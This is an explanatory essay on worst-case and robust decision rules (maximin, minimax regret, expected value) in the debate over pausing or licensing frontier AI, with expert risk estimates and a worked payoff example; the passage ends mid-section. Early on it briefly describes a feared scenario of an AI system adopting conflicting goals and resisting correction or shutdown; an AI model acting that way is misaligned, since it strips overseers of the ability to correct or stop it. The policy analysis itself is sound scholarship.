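# Worst-case and robust decision rules in the debate over pausing, licensing or capping frontier AI

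## The choice regulators face and what they do not know

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options when their outcomes are uncertain. The most familiar rule multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. This requires probabilities that people can agree on, which worst-case and robust rules do not need. Worst-case rules rank options only by the worst result each could bring, while robust rules favor an option that performs acceptably across a wide range of assumptions. Statisticians and economists developed most of these rules in the twentieth century, and they now matter to the debate over whether governments should pause, license or cap the development of frontier AI.

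Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. Many people expect it to bring large gains in medicine, science and income. Many people, including some who build the models, also fear a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides the feared routes to human extinction into two kinds. In the first, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for instance by making a pathogen deadlier than any natural one. In the second, an AI system adopts goals that conflict with human interests and resists attempts to correct it or shut it down.

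A regulator here is any public body with power over developers, from a national agency to a group of governments acting under a treaty. Most proposals are close to one of three options. The regulator can let developers proceed without new limits, leaving them to decide what to train and release under existing law. It can license and pace, which means requiring official permission to train or release certain models and using limits on speed, computing power or risk to slow but not stop the growth of capabilities. Or it can impose a pause, a halt to building more capable models that lasts for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. The boundaries between these options are not exact. For example, a cap on computing power is a form of pacing while developers still have room to grow under it, but it becomes a pause once they reach it and the regulator refuses to raise it.

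### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people use the word "risk" for two different conditions. In the first, the chances are measurable. For example, an insurer with records on thousands of drivers can make a defensible estimate of next year's accidents. In the second, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty, a person can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

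John Maynard Keynes made the same division. He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, and he thought the weather was only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He wrote of such things, "We simply do not know." People have to act anyway, and Keynes thought they relied on a few conventions, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present or going along with the average opinion. He expected those conventions to collapse when people most needed them. Both appear in the AI debate, where some people point out that earlier technologies did not wipe out humanity and others quote the median of an expert survey.

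Bounded uncertainty lies between risk and Knightian uncertainty. The regulator knows only a range for the probability of an outcome. If the chance of disaster is known to lie between 1.99 and 2 percent, the regulator is in practice dealing with risk, but a range of 1 to 99 percent is in practice no more useful than having no range. Ignorance lies beyond Knightian uncertainty, because even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

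A problem can move along this scale as evidence comes in, which gives regulators a reason to wait and learn before they act. But waiting also does harm, and no one can calculate how much without the information that regulators would be waiting for. Both camps in the AI debate use the argument for waiting, opponents of new limits to delay regulation and supporters of a pause to delay building AI.

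### Estimates of an AI catastrophe

The published estimates put frontier AI towards the wide end of the scale. They began to draw much more public attention in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and gave an estimate, which Fortune (2026) quoted. The estimate is for future systems, and Hubinger considers the current risk low, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. A month later, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gave a much higher estimate and called for a pause now. Geoffrey Irving is a former chief scientist of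 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for studying advanced AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected other well-known estimates, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Surveys reach more people and mostly find lower estimates. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives the medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) made in May and June 2026. The same institute ran a months-long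 tournament in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) distrust all such estimates but consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives that study's threshold for a catastrophe.

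| Whose estimate | Outcome | Time span | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | No date; actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide it | About 50% |
| Hubinger, in Fortune | AI kills all humans | Next decade | "greater than 10 percent" |
| Hinton, in Axios | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Amodei, in Axios | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
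| AI researchers in 2023, from AI Impacts | Something like human extinction | Varies with the wording | Median 5% (10% on one wording) |
| AI experts in 2022, from Narayanan and Kapoor | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, from Narayanan and Kapoor | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Experts in 2026, from the Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
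| Experts in late 2025, from IDM | Over a million deaths, over US$100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Few of these rows measure the same thing. Swoboda and colleagues complain that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The same panel's medians for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by that year were 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress. Anyone who quotes "the experts' estimate" without naming the outcome could be off by a factor of ten or more.

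Different definitions do not explain all of the spread in estimates. In the 2022 tournament, everyone answered the same question about extinction by 2100, yet a quarter of the AI experts put the probability at 12 percent or more and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or less. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

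Some people who give these figures also warn against reading them too literally. Irving does not claim that the 50 percent is precise. It reflects several basic, unresolved debates about AI, which Irving expects to stay open until it is too late to change course. Axios similarly says that a 10 percent estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A number used that way is closer to a description of Knightian uncertainty than to a measured risk.

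### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use these estimates at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trustworthy model. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

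They also deny that a good track record is a reason to trust someone's judgment, and they support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. To be 95 percent confident of seeing the first forecaster come out ahead, an examiner would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and around a trillion under another. A habit of exaggerating remote dangers could therefore go unnoticed forever. They suspect that such a habit exists, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

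Their last step is the political argument that a state owes people a justification they could reasonably accept when it restricts their freedom. They argue that a guess about extinction is not enough, especially when the restriction is burdensome and the burden falls much more heavily on some people than others.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that the critics make forecasts too, since calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that restrictions on AI development would increase the danger, and they favor policies that suit a range of risk estimates. These positions raise the questions of how large the increase would be and what range the policies should cover. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, also offers a case where numbers helped. In the winter of 2021–22, respected outlets published confident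 articles saying that Russia would not invade Ukraine. Metaculus's combined forecast of an invasion was 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24.

The Ukraine case is weaker evidence than it seems, because wars have happened before and that question was resolved within three months, and neither holds for extinction by 2100. The case supports forecasting the warning signs of an AI catastrophe, which Hickman thinks is much of the value for policymakers, better than it supports any estimate of the catastrophe's probability. Hickman's first point is harder to answer. If no track record can show that a forecast of 1 percent is too high when the truth is one in a million, none can show that a forecast of one in a million is right. The critique therefore undermines low estimates as much as high ones, and it gives no reason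 to treat "no new limits" as the neutral choice.

An older dispute in economics underlies this one. Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. The philosopher Jon Elster answered that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. Both have a point. If a regulator weighs outcomes by their probabilities, any decision it makes about AI is consistent with some views of the odds and inconsistent with others, but that doesn't mean the regulator has good grounds for those odds.

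The mathematician Timothy Gowers combines the two attitudes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position on the danger. He also reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the effort would be worthwhile, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This calculation works whether the danger is 1 percent or 50 percent, but applying it requires knowing that the work would lower the danger by a tenth of a percentage point, and evidence for that is no easier to find than evidence for the size of the danger.

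### Dominance, expected value and the standing example

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) use decision theory to describe the problem as a list of available actions, a list of states of the world (the ways the facts outside the chooser's control might turn out), and a number for how good each action is in each state. The chooser does not know which state is true.

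The table below puts the regulator's problem in that form, and later sections apply each decision rule to it. The numbers are made up only so that the rules can be compared. Zero stands for the world roughly as it is today.

| Option | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed without new limits | +100 | −1,000 |
| License and pace | +80 | −60 |
| Pause | 0 | −10 |

If AI turns out to be safe, licensing and pacing gives up a fifth of the benefits and a pause gives up all of them. If AI turns out to be dangerous, proceeding ends in catastrophe, licensing and pacing allows serious but limited harm, and a pause still results in a small loss because the models already in use remain.

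The least controversial step is to discard dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. For example, a clumsier licensing scheme might be worth +70 if AI is safe and −90 if it is dangerous. Licensing and pacing is better in both cases, so a regulator can drop the clumsier scheme without knowing the odds. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers on this step, but no agreement on how to choose among the remaining options. All three options in the standing example survive, because proceeding is best if AI is safe, a pause is best if it is dangerous, and licensing and pacing beats a pause in the first case and proceeding in the second.

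Expected value is the usual way to break the deadlock. It is the sum of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Write *p* for the probability that AI proves dangerous, so that 1 − *p* is the probability that it proves safe. Then:

- Proceed: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*
- License and pace: 80(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = 80 − 140*p*
- Pause: 0(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = −10*p*

Proceeding and licensing have equal expected value when 100 − 1,100*p* = 80 − 140*p*, which gives *p* = 20/960, or about 2.1 percent. Licensing and pausing have equal expected value when 80 − 140*p* = −10*p*, which gives *p* = 80/130, or about 61.5 percent. Proceeding therefore has the highest expected value when *p* is below about 2.1 percent, licensing when *p* is between about 2.1 and 61.5 percent, and pausing when *p* is higher. If licensing were not available, pausing would have a higher expected value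 than proceeding when *p* is above about 9.2 percent.

| Probability of danger | Proceed | License and pace | Pause | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95.8 | 79.5 | −0.04 | Proceed |
| 3% | 67 | 75.8 | −0.3 | License and pace |
| 10% | −10 | 66 | −1 | License and pace |
| 50% | −450 | 10 | −5 | License and pace |
| 70% | −670 | −18 | −7 | Pause |

The first two rows use the median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. These estimates differ by less than three percentage points but lead to different policies, while raising the probability from 3 to 50 percent leaves the policy unchanged. In a comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a risk researcher argued that a probability of doom matters only in relation to a specific decision, so the first step is to find the thresholds at which the decision would change.

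Those thresholds depend on the payoffs, which people also dispute. If the catastrophe counted as −10,000 instead of −1,000, proceeding would be the best choice only below about 0.2 percent, and even someone who accepted the superforecasters' median would favor licensing. Irving's 50 percent falls in the licensing band of the standing example, but Irving wants a pause. That is consistent with expecting licensing to work less well than the example assumes. Someone who scored it at −100 in the dangerous state would switch to a pause at about 47 percent.

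Published estimates also need adjusting before they can stand in for the table's *p*, the chance that AI is dangerous if nobody restrains it. Forecasters normally estimate the chance that a catastrophe will actually happen, and as Hickman notes, their answers include the chance that governments step in. Many of them consider that chance high. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster who puts catastrophe at 5 percent, and thinks governments would prevent half of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, believes that *p* is 10 percent. Using the 5 percent to argue against intervening would be a mistake, because that figure already includes the benefits of intervention.

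A regulator who takes the spread of expert opinion seriously may end up with only a range. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. At the bottom of that range, proceeding has an expected value of 97, compared with 80 for licensing and pacing. At the top, the values are −32 and 63. Because the better policy depends on the estimate, a regulator with no reason to favor some point within the range cannot use expected value to choose between them.

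## Maximin: choosing the option with the least bad worst case

A regulator who cannot defend any one probability can set probabilities aside and compare options by their worst outcomes alone. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought it into statistics in the 1940s. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, stated it for losses instead of gains. In that version the chooser minimizes the maximum loss, so statisticians call the rule "minimax". (Minimax regret, despite its name, is a different rule.)

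Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, gives the version for gains. Write *v*(*x*, *s*) for the value of option *x* in state *s*. Each option has a security level, which is the lowest value it can produce in any state:

security level of *x* = min over *s* of *v*(*x*, *s*)

The regulator then picks the option with the highest security level, maximizing the minimum. The table adds the security levels to the running example.

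| Option | AI proves safe | AI proves dangerous | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed without new limits | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| License and pace | +80 | −60 | −60 |
| Pause | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Maximin selects the pause however large the benefits of AI are. If safe AI were worth +1,000,000 instead of +100, the worst outcomes would still be −1,000, −60 and −10. The size of the gaps between the worst outcomes makes no difference either. Maximin would still choose the pause over a licensing scheme whose worst outcome was −11.

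To apply maximin, a regulator needs to know only which of any two outcomes is worse, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. This helps when one outcome is extinction, because expected value needs a number for that loss, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that no formula supplies an agreed one. In the running example, making the catastrophe ten times worse changes the expected-value thresholds but not the maximin choice.

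Ignoring the size of gains and losses can also lead to bad choices. The encyclopedia compares an option that yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in another with an option that yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up 8 in one scenario to gain 1 in the other. Sniedovich gives a more extreme case with ten scenarios, where one option yields 3 in all of them and another yields 2 in one and between 100 and 900 in the rest. Maximin selects the option that always yields 3.

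Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, the choice maximin recommends also has the best expected value under the least favorable probabilities. In the standing example, those probabilities are a 100 percent chance that AI is dangerous, so a regulator who follows maximin makes the same choice as one who is certain of danger. Wald thought the rule generally reasonable when the true probabilities do not exist or the chooser does not know them, but he did not defend the least favorable probabilities as a belief about the world. Sniedovich suggests seeing what the rule gives up as an insurance premium. Compared with proceeding, a pause gives up 100 if AI is safe and gains 990 if it is dangerous. Compared with licensing, it gives up 80 and gains 50, so the premium is much larger relative to the protection.

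### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which uses it to work out what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls did not think it suited most decisions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls found it plausible:

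- The chooser has no probabilities for the outcomes, or only extremely insecure ones.
- The chooser "cares very little, if anything," for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes "that one can hardly accept".

Rawls thought the case for maximin was clearest when all of these conditions held to the highest degree. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, compares such a case to a bet in which a person can lose a great deal but cannot win anything that matters.

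In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend precaution in environmental policy. In his example, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, since being shot is worse than a slap. Sunstein notes that A might be better if we knew that it almost always paid the $100 and that B almost always led to the slap. But when the odds are unknown, risking being shot for an extra $50 looks foolhardy.

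Gardiner concluded that when Rawls's conditions hold, governments should take precautions against the worst case, and named this the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. Buying insurance is an everyday example. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would justify a ban. Climate change qualified, in Gardiner's view, because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that no single scale from weak to strong can rank these practices.

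Gardiner's example is persuasive largely because the prize, an extra $50, is trivial next to being shot. If option A instead offered a cure for the chooser's sick child, many people would hesitate to reject it, even with no idea of the odds. People who disagree about pausing AI often disagree about whether the benefits of continuing are more like the $50 or the cure.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

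Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) agrees that no standard method exists for calculating them. Asking AI systems does not help much. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a large survey of AI researchers. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly toward higher risk. Language models also learn from much the same human writing, so their answers are not 241 independent opinions.

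The case against maximin is that insecure probabilities still contain information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that estimates can differ because forecasters assume different safeguards, institutions and chances of recovery, and that stating those assumptions could remove some of the disagreement. Hickman adds that numerical forecasts let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. But forecasters in the 2022 tournament still differed widely after months of argument over a single question. Frontier AI meets Rawls's condition, which requires only that probabilities be extremely insecure, but it does not meet the stricter version, which requires that nothing at all be known. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is between 0.25 and 12 percent has some information that maximin does not use.

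It is much harder to argue that regulators should care little about the gains. In the standing example, a pause gives up everything safe AI would have brought. Sunstein doubts that governments could be so indifferent even about climate policy, because cutting emissions quickly would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. Rawls's condition also describes the attitude of a particular chooser. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* calls it a psychological assumption, and a regulator cannot simply assume it of everyone else. A patient waiting for a new treatment may care a great deal about what AI could add to today's medicine.

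A defender of maximin can answer that a person can meet the condition of caring little for gains and still value them. The economist Jonathan Aldred, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, a regulator could value new medicines highly and still refuse to accept any chance of extinction to get them. This is hard to apply consistently. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, points out that people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things they value. A society that refused every such trade on behalf of humanity would also have to refuse many other technologies with some conceivable path to disaster.

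Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate global enforcement. However, Rawls's condition applies to every option that maximin rejects, and in the standing example that includes licensing, whose worst outcome is −60, representing serious but limited harm. Rawls's conditions therefore give a good reason to reject proceeding without limits, but a much weaker reason to prefer a pause to licensing.

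Supporters of a pause can reply that the −60 is too optimistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so regulators should set conservative limits rather than risk crossing a catastrophic threshold. If so, a licensing office could approve a disastrous model in good faith, and the worst outcome of licensing might be close to −1,000. That would make both alternatives to a pause unacceptable. The choice between licensing and a pause therefore depends largely on whether licensing can reliably limit the damage.

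Critics of the whole debate would say that AI extinction fails Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that claims about extinction lack empirical support and work more as ideology than as science. It says regulators should concentrate on harms that are already observable, such as bias, job losses and the concentration of computing power. But a lack of observed cases does not by itself make a threat unrealistic, since no one could observe human extinction before it happened. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a median probability of 5 percent to something like extinction, well above what most people would dismiss as fantasy.

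The requirement also conflicts with the claim that nobody knows the odds. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it some probability. Phillips-Robins argues that regulators need numbers to set a sensible plausibility threshold, and that once they have them, they might as well use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The most natural reply is that people can sometimes tell that one chance is trivial without being able to estimate the chances that aren't. For example, a doctor may rule out a rare tropical disease in a patient who has never traveled, yet have no idea which of two more likely diseases the patient has. That kind of judgment is enough for Gardiner's requirement, but it means maximin relies on probabilities more than it first appears to.

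### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, from weakest to strongest. The first is that the argument is trivial. If people could remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for $1, they should pay it, and they would not need a theory to tell them so. In real disputes, removing the danger is expensive. The objection is not quite fair to Gardiner, because A would still turn out better than B if it paid the $100, so the example does require a choice under uncertainty. But the objection does weaken the argument for a pause. Someone who admits that the lost benefits matter has to drop Rawls's condition about gains and find another reason for maximin. Some writers on the environment have defended the rule even when it is costly, a position Sunstein considers far from obviously right.

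Economists also argued against Rawls that only someone with infinite risk aversion would choose this way. Most people would accept a slightly lower minimum for a much better chance of doing well. Phillips-Robins illustrates the point with a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts see a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem. A regulator who follows maximin must reject the drug, because in the worst case it harms large numbers of people.

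Sunstein rejects this objection because risk aversion means disliking a risk more than its odds justify, and under Knightian uncertainty no one knows the odds. The drug example gives a probability, so it does not test maximin under those conditions. Sunstein accepts that the objection has some force when people know a range of probabilities. If everyone agreed that the chance of a terrible outcome was between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, a strict follower of maximin could still have to eliminate that chance, whatever the sacrifice.

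*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if the probabilities are unfavorable because nobody can state them precisely. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Sunstein's reply defends maximin only as a response to ambiguity, so it does not help someone who favors a pause because extinction deserves special weight whatever its probability.

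That person could use a less extreme rule. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that a rational person can give more weight to worse outcomes while still giving some to better ones. For example, a cautious person might weight the best outcome by the square of its probability and give the remaining weight to the worse outcomes. In the standing example, a 90 percent chance that AI is safe would then count as 81 percent. With this weighting, licensing becomes better than proceeding once the chance of danger passes about 1 percent, instead of 2.1 percent, and a pause becomes better than licensing at about 38 percent, instead of 61.5 percent. Maximin is the limiting case, in which the better outcomes get no weight.

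Buchak also argues that when policymakers do not know how someone feels about risk, they should presume that the person is as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. Buchak applies this to future generations, who will live with the results of climate policy but cannot be consulted about it. The argument applies only partly to AI, because people now alive would bear much of the danger from AI and would miss many of its benefits if it were restricted, and regulators can ask them about both.

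Friedman raises a more basic objection, that uncertainty in Knight's sense does not exist. Phillips-Robins extends this to regulators, arguing that a government, unlike a person offered a bet, cannot decline to choose, since doing nothing about AI is also a policy. Phillips-Robins accepts that people judge probabilities poorly, but concludes that policymakers should try to improve their estimates instead of giving up on them.

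Sunstein sides with Elster against Friedman. An observer could work out probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs still face real uncertainty. A person can also pick a ball from an urn without knowing how many of its 250 balls are blue and how many are green, and the pick reveals nothing about the contents. Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and on what basis anyone could say.

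A regulator can use each side's argument to check the other's. In the standing example, a pause has the highest expected value only if the chance of danger is above 61.5 percent. A regulator who chooses a pause therefore acts as if the chance were that high, and should be able to explain why the choice is right if it is not. Saying that the odds are unknown is not enough, and the case for caution has to rest on the outcomes themselves. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, who think that under such uncertainty maximin is no more rational than maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. In the standing example, maximax selects proceeding without new limits.

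Sunstein gives most weight to the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators of food, air pollution or workplace safety see many similar cases and can count them. Even for pandemics or climate change, they may be able to put the chance of catastrophe between, for example, 2 and 30 percent. Sunstein accepts this but adds that exotic cases do arise, and "in fact we are living with some of them." Frontier AI is at least close to being one. Still, most published estimates fall within some range, and a regulator who trusts that range has better tools than maximin.

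Sunstein also describes a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards, each with an unknown chance of catastrophe. It faces as many other hazards that are bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known chances of between 1 and 90 percent. Removing any hazard is expensive. A society that follows maximin starts with the potentially catastrophic ones, and removing even one might use up the budget and leave nothing for an extremely bad hazard with a 90 percent chance of happening. A poorly informed society could impoverish itself this way. Engineered diseases and other new technologies also carry unknown chances of catastrophe, so a government that used maximin only for AI would have to explain why. It could point to stronger evidence of danger from AI, but that would again mean comparing likelihoods.

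### Sunstein's verdict on regulation and AI

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. Another version of the abstract of *Maximin* settles for "not a good idea". The article allows four exceptions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that removing them may be worthwhile in expected value.
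- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty.
- The probabilities have "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

When the worst cases are bad enough and likely enough, ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports removing them, so maximin adds little. Sunstein sees a difficulty for maximin under Knightian uncertainty and fat tails if removing the danger would also be very costly or destroy very large gains. He also warns about "miracles", extraordinarily large benefits with a low or unknown probability. Many people expect AI to produce both miracles and worst cases.

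Sunstein's other writing is more favorable to maximin. *Averting Catastrophe* argues that the rule may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. The 2024 essay says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more." But it also concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, with AI as one of its examples. If people take too many precautions as a result, Sunstein writes, "well, so be it." Sunstein does not offer this as a proof, and the essay's opening note describes the final paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

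These positions are compatible if protective measures can be strong without removing the worst case entirely. Sunstein proposes asking how much worse one option's worst case is than another's, and how much would be lost by following maximin. In the running example, moving from proceeding to licensing improves the worst outcome by 940 and gives up 20 if AI is safe. Moving from licensing to a pause improves it by another 50 and gives up another 80. The first move looks well worth making even without probabilities, while the second is doubtful unless the last 50 points of harm matter far more than the 80 points of benefit. This comparison needs more information than maximin does, because the regulator must judge how much worse one outcome is than another, not just which is worse.

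Sunstein finds indirect support for this approach in experiments on how people want to distribute goods and services. Most participants preferred to raise the average as far as possible while letting nobody fall below a decent minimum, rather than maximize the average alone or follow Rawls in focusing on the worst-off. A regulator could likewise set a floor, such as −100, and discard any option that might fall below it. That would rule out proceeding, and the regulator would need other grounds to choose between licensing and a pause.

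### What maximin needs from the facts

Maximin can rank options without probabilities, but only if their worst outcomes differ. Those outcomes differ widely in the standing example, but they may not for real policies. Phillips-Robins considers an official preparing for a pandemic, whose available policies can reduce the danger but not eliminate it. The worst case is then the same for every policy, so maximin cannot help the official choose. The same would be true of AI if a catastrophe remained possible under a pause, for instance because a rival developer ignored the pause.

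Maximin also requires someone to list the possible states. Sniedovich stresses that a chooser who applies the rule knows only that the true state is on the list, not which states are more likely. The least likely state on the list therefore has as much influence as any other, while a state left off the list has none. If a regulator removed the dangerous state from the standing example, the worst outcomes would become +100, +80 and 0, and maximin would select proceeding without limits. If the regulator instead added a state in which a pause led to an outcome of −70 and licensing did no worse than its current −60, maximin would select licensing.

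Earlier uses of the rule show how much can go wrong at this stage. Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops and Elster to nuclear power, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. In 1983 Elster considered sun, wind and water too uncertain to be more than "interesting side options" as energy sources. Sunstein asks what probability Elster was implicitly assuming.

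## Minimax regret: limiting the largest avoidable loss

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book and objected to its pessimism. As Dominitz and Manski recount, Savage proposed a different way to find an option that does tolerably well in every state, by comparing its outcome in each state with the best outcome any available option would have achieved there. The gap is the option's regret in that state. If a pause leaves the world at 0 when proceeding would have brought +100, the pause has a regret of 100, even though nothing has gone wrong.

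With *v*(*x*, *s*) again standing for the value of option *x* in state *s*, and *d* for any available option:

regret of *x* in *s* = [max over *d* of *v*(*d*, *s*)] − *v*(*x*, *s*)

Under the minimax regret rule, the regulator finds each option's largest regret over all the states and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is never negative, and it is zero for the option that turns out best. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes it as a measure of how much worse decisions become because the chooser does not know the true state.

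In the running example, the best outcome if AI is safe is +100, from proceeding, and the best outcome if AI is dangerous is −10, from pausing. An option's regret in each case is the best outcome for that case minus the option's own outcome.

| Option | Regret if AI proves safe | Regret if AI proves dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed without new limits | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| License and pace | 20 | 50 | 50 |
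| Pause | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret selects licensing and pacing. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it selected the pause, because −10 is better than −60. Minimax regret also counts the 100 points that a pause gives up if AI is safe, which is more than the 50 points of avoidable harm under licensing.

This result depends on licensing keeping the damage small. If licensing's outcome in the dangerous state were worse than −110, its regret there would be above 100 and the pause would have the smallest maximum regret. A supporter of a pause who expects a licensing office to approve a disastrous model sooner or later is in effect assuming an outcome worse than −110.

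Unlike maximin, minimax regret also depends on the size of the benefits. Suppose safe AI is worth *B* if the regulator proceeds, four fifths of *B* under licensing and nothing under a pause. The rule then selects a pause only if *B* is below 50. It selects licensing if *B* is between 50 and 4,950, the point at which the fifth of *B* lost under licensing reaches 990, and proceeding if *B* is higher.

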